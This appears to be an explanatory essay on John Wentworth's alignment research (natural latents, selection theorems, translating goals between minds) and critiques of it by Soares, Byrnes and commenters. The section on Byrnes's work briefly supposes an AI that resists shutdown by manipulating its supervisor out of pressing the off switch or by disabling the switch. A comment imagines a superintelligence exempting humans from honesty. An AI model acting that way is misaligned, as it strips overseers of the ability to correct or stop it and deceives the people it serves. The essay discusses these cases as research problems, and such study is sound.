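Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there may be no ghosts. Wentworth concludes that it is a type error to talk about values "actually being satisfied" outside the model that defines their inputs. The pointers problem is to define what it means for something in the world, or in another model, to correspond to a person's latent variables, and to find out which things do.

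If an AI tries to help a person using that person's model of the world, it will repeat the model's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the inputs to the person's utility function.

This can also happen with the marble. Suppose an agent wants the marble to be low, and its model of the 16-slot box assumes that the box always stands upright. A better model allows the box to turn over, so "low" could mean either "in slots 1 to 4" or "in the row nearest the floor". The two meanings agree when the box is upright but disagree when it is upside down, and nothing in the old model determines which one the agent meant. The agent might have a view about this once it understood the choice, so the right translation may itself depend on the agent's preferences.

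### Proving what type a goal will have

Coherence theorems, which derive expected utility from the requirement that an agent not waste resources, cover only the outcomes of bets. AI researchers often define utility over states of the world even when the agent has no way to bet on all of them. Human goals take latent variables as inputs, and many of these could never be used to settle a bet. For example, someone can care whether a person who disappeared ten years ago went on to live a happy life, though nobody may ever find out.

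In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth proposes to derive the type of a goal instead of choosing it. A selection theorem identifies the kinds of agent that natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit tend to produce in a broad class of environments.

Coherence theorems are results of this sort. Someone who will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry, loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Someone who never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain must price the two tickets at a total of $1, and an observer can read these prices as probabilities. More generally, if no other strategy does at least as well as an agent's in every case and better in some, the agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Selection that removes wasteful agents should therefore leave expected utility maximizers.

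In the comments on *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Edouard Harris suggests that one can still model an agent as choosing between lotteries over outcomes it can't actually bet on. Wentworth replies that the probabilities in those lotteries would have to come from somewhere other than the theorem. He wants a result that explains the nontrivial sense in which a bacterium, but not a rock, approximates a utility maximizer.

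Wentworth expects that evolved agents tend to have goals about natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different minds would form because of how the world is structured. Nobody has proved this. He also hopes to show that selection produces agents with separate parts for goals, world models and search. Retargeting an AI's search would require this separation. Simulated evolution has produced modular systems when the task varied in a modular way, but Wentworth knew of no general theorem.

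One of his arguments for modularity appears to contain a sign error. He argues that selection more easily finds broad peaks, which are designs that still work after small changes to their parameters, and that peaks are broadest when parameters interact little. But if a design loses x² + y² in performance when its two parameters are off by x and y, adding an interaction that makes the loss x² + y² + 1.2xy enlarges the region of acceptable designs by 25%, because an error in one parameter can now compensate for an error in the other. His other arguments don't depend on this step.

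### Natural latents

The hope that an AI will share people's concepts depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis. *The Pragmascope Idea* divides this hypothesis into three claims: distant parts of the world interact through fairly small summaries, many kinds of mind come to use some of these summaries, and the summaries match things humans recognize.

The telephone theorem supports the claim about small summaries. Information about the start of a long chain can only shrink, as bits of optimization do, but it can't fall below zero. The losses must therefore approach zero, and the remaining information is effectively conserved. In a box of gas, collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules until an observer can predict little beyond what follows from the energy, volume and number of particles. This would be true even for a superintelligence, unless it knew the starting state exactly.

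Natural latents make the idea more precise. A latent variable Λ is natural over two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
2. Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Two of the 16-slot boxes sit on a table. Someone tips the table toward either the bottom rows or the top rows, with equal probability, and shakes it. Each marble ends up in a random slot on the lower side of its box. The tilt's direction is a natural latent over the two marbles' positions because either marble reveals the tilt, and once an observer knows the tilt, seeing one marble doesn't help predict the other's slot.

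Other latents meet only one condition. "The tilt and the exact slot of the left marble" makes the marbles independent, but the right marble doesn't reveal the left one's slot. A variable that always equals 0 is trivial to work out from either marble, but it leaves their positions correlated.

Real cases fit the definition only approximately. Suppose each marble independently ends up on the wrong side 10% of the time. Seeing one marble then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the tilt, almost half of the original bit. But if there are nine boxes on each half of the table, seeing either half leaves less than 0.005 bits. Similarly, each sizable chunk of a gas gives nearly the same estimate of the gas's temperature, and the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

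The pear tree's health may be natural in this sense over two halves of its crown. A root disease shows in both halves, so you can detect it from either one. Damage to a single branch shows only in the half with that branch, although the owner may care about that too.

### Carrying a target from one mind to another

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can guarantee that its concept is a function of another agent's concepts. Their central theorem is that any latent M that satisfies mediation determines any latent R that satisfies redundancy.

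The exact case has a short proof. By redundancy, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given M. This is possible only if R has just one possible value once M is known.

The approximate version bounds the uncertainty that remains about R:

H(R|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given M, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about R that either part leaves. With one marble on each half of the table, the bound is 0.94 bits, which is almost useless for a 1-bit variable. With nine on each half, it is under 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Either batch usually shows the majority side in the other, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Knowing the bias therefore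 leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first batch.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, then by the theorem it is a function g of any such latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice's latent must be natural if it is a function of every such latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself, because knowing either one trivially makes the two independent. So X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

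This is how a target could survive translation. If Alice's utility function is u_A, then Bob can use

u_B(λ) = u_A(g(λ))

where λ is the value of his own latent. Suppose Alice wants the table tipped toward the bottom rows, while Bob has no concept of tilt and tracks only the slot of the left marble. Bob can still pursue her goal, because the marble's row reveals the tilt.

The guarantee covers only the predictions the two agents share. While the box stands upright, "in slots 1 to 4" and "nearest the floor" always take the same value, so each is a function of the other and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. An AI that can turn the box over still has to choose between them. This is a serious limit for alignment, since a powerful optimizer may well create situations that the person's model never covered. Wentworth and Lorell likewise expect a scientific concept to carry over to a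 new theory only insofar as the old theory's predictions were correct.

Translation can also lose what made a concept worth caring about. Suppose a family hears noises in two rooms on the same nights and blames a ghost, while a visitor who makes the same predictions about the noises blames wind in the chimney. If "the ghost is active" is a natural latent over the noises, we can use the theorem to translate it into "the wind is blowing down the chimney". The translation preserves every prediction about the noises, but it doesn't preserve the goal of making the ghost happy, because wind has no feelings.

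### People as learners of their own values

Even a perfect translation needs a utility function to translate, and people often don't know what they value. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth reports that an agent model resolved his most pressing confusions about the type signature of human values. He probably means the model in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, which he wrote with Lorell. In that model, learning *about* something differs from adapting to an environment because it requires an internal representation that one updates on evidence. People learn about their values this way, with reward (the brain's signals that something is good or bad) as the evidence.

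For example, someone might start out thinking there is an even chance that they value gardening. Suppose they would enjoy 80% of days in the garden if they value it and 40% if they don't. After three enjoyable days, the odds are 8 to 1 that they value it. If they then discover that a new medicine would have made any activity enjoyable, those days are no longer evidence about gardening.

On this account, a person's values are a latent variable in that person's model, and reward is evidence about those values, not the optimization target. That explains how people can be wrong about what they want, and why they might refuse a drug that would give them constant pleasure. But the account has trouble with someone who enjoys hurting people and sincerely wishes they didn't, because their reward signal seems to be evidence for a value they reject. People also decide which rewards to seek based on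 what they already think they value, so the evidence isn't fully independent of the belief it is supposed to test. The account also doesn't solve the pointers problem, since an assistant would have to translate both the tree and the person's uncertain views about how much the tree matters.

### Whether the mathematics supports the claims

Nate Soares had independently pursued a similar hope at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he examined Wentworth's work. In 2023 he praised Wentworth's intuitions but called the technical ideas oversold and underwhelming. One of his examples was an argument related to selection theorems. Agents whose preferences depend on their past may behave like a group with several utility functions, accepting only changes that leave no member worse off. Wentworth had argued that markets behave this way and are therefore a better model of intelligence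 than single agents. Such a market would refuse a deal that costs Alice $1 and gives Bob $3, and then refuse one that costs Bob $1 and gives Alice $3, although the two together would leave each $2 richer. Soares pointed out that sensible traders would accept both deals or compensate each other, and he reports that Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation.

His main complaint was that an early theorem on natural abstractions applied only to infinitely many variables, so it couldn't explain the concept of a window: "There are only finitely many windows!" Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations. According to the 2024 update, natural latents basically solved this problem. The 2025 theorem supports this claim, since its error bound holds for as few as two marbles.

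Soares also objected that another of Wentworth's theorems assumed that a small summary of the data exists, when the interesting question was why such summaries exist. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap, and natural latents only partly close it. If two marbles are correlated but every combination of their slots is possible, they have no exact natural latent, because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) can be equal for every combination only if both are constant. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when the parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines. They give intuitive reasons to expect approximate natural latents in gases and repeated coin flips, but they don't prove that trees or windows have them.

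Practical tests haven't filled this gap. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would use natural latents inside an image-generating network to let a user, for example, move one person's head. It didn't work very well, and they considered the project a major mistake because it taught them little. Several weeks of applying the theory to fluid mechanics produced nothing notable either. They deliberately tried the quickest and crudest methods, so these failures are only weak evidence against the theory.

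There is better evidence that minds share concepts in practice. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. Different neural networks also develop similar internal representations, many of which humans can interpret. But these networks learned from human-made text and photographs, so the similarity may come partly from the data.

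### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

Soares suspected that a definition loose enough to include windows would include a great many natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind used would depend on its design, training and goals. In the discussion of *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), the commenter who doubted that an AI would find "love" or "humor" natural adds that the way people revise their values as they learn also depends on how human minds work, so an AI with the right concepts today might extend them differently later. Another commenter replies that an AI with a humanlike mind would be more likely to contain the concepts, but that developers would be no better at pointing to them.

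*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for mostly using examples such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and very rarely "friendship" or "loyalty", although discussions of alignment often concern such concepts. It proposes a set of test cases that runs from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. A commenter doubts that even "chair" is natural, because what unites stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats is that one person can sit on them. Another commenter, discussing honesty, argues that people don't call an ant trap dishonest, perhaps because they don't see ants as partners in communication, and that a superintelligence might see humans the same way. The post's author agrees that different agents will end up with different concepts, but hopes that some are useful enough for nearly all agents to adopt.

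Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, applies a similar criticism to concepts that developers might want an AI to care about. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he looks for a True Name for manipulation. Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown, depends on this concept because an AI that talks its supervisor out of pressing the off switch is no more corrigible than one that disables the switch.

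Byrnes argues that people distinguish manipulation from honest advice by tracing an action back to somebody's free will, which they imagine as having no causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the result to Bob's will. This makes manipulation a simple concept, but only within a mistaken picture of the world, since even a person's deepest desires have causes. As an AI gets better at predicting people, it will model their choices as results of their biology and circumstances. The distinction will then lose its basis, since honest advice and brainwashing both change what a person wants.

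He considers several repairs and finds none adequate. Demski's approach to agency tests whether ends are easier to predict than means, but a brainwashed person who pursues a new goal cleverly still passes. One could also require an AI not to optimize, in Flint's broad sense, for what people end up wanting. But an AI that explains something difficult has to aim for its listener to understand, and changing someone's beliefs often changes their desires.

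Wentworth replied that general intelligence probably works by dividing problems into smaller ones. He argued that if the part working on one subproblem could take over the resources of the others, the whole system would fail, so every general intelligence needs some form of non-manipulation among its own parts. He admitted that this argument doesn't show what the concept is. Byrnes answered that the human brain has no such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater to wear that evening keeps the evening in mind, so they don't choose a dryer setting that would shrink the sweater. Wentworth countered that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Another commenter thought the question remained even for a mind that works on one problem at a time. People set reminders to buy food, but they don't make themselves vomit to get hungrier and buy more.

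Byrnes has shown that the everyday concept of manipulation rests on a false assumption, but it could still have a sound replacement. Physicists kept much of the everyday idea of heat while discarding the idea that it is a fluid. Wentworth's argument gives some reason to look for a similar replacement for manipulation, but nobody has produced one.

### What the theory still lacks

The 2025 update calls natural latents a foothold and lists what they leave unexplained. They indicate which information a model needs to pass around, but not how to represent it. For example, they might identify temperature and volume as variables in a gas law without giving the law itself. The theory also doesn't explain how to go from a summary back to realistic detail, such as a plausible arrangement of molecules in one corner of the gas.

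Wentworth also asks why people describe so many systems with boxes and connecting lines, as in circuit diagrams, and whether this format works for every natural abstraction. One commenter thinks people use it because of human limitations. A diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C would need too many arrows for anyone to follow, although a computer simulation can produce the number.

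Less is known about how a trained network comes to represent structure in the world. Wentworth wants a method that works without knowing the structure in advance, so that researchers could discover natural abstractions by looking inside networks. He expects singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn from data, to be a necessary tool. A commenter objects that the theory's basic version describes a learner that considers every setting of a network's parameters, while actual training explores only settings near the current ones and may never reach a solution that the theory favors.

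Critics in the same discussion think the program is trying to explain too much at once. One says it groups particular objects, such as one tree, with categories, such as trees in general, even though the two work differently. Another compares looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, and expects the answer to consist of many separate ideas.
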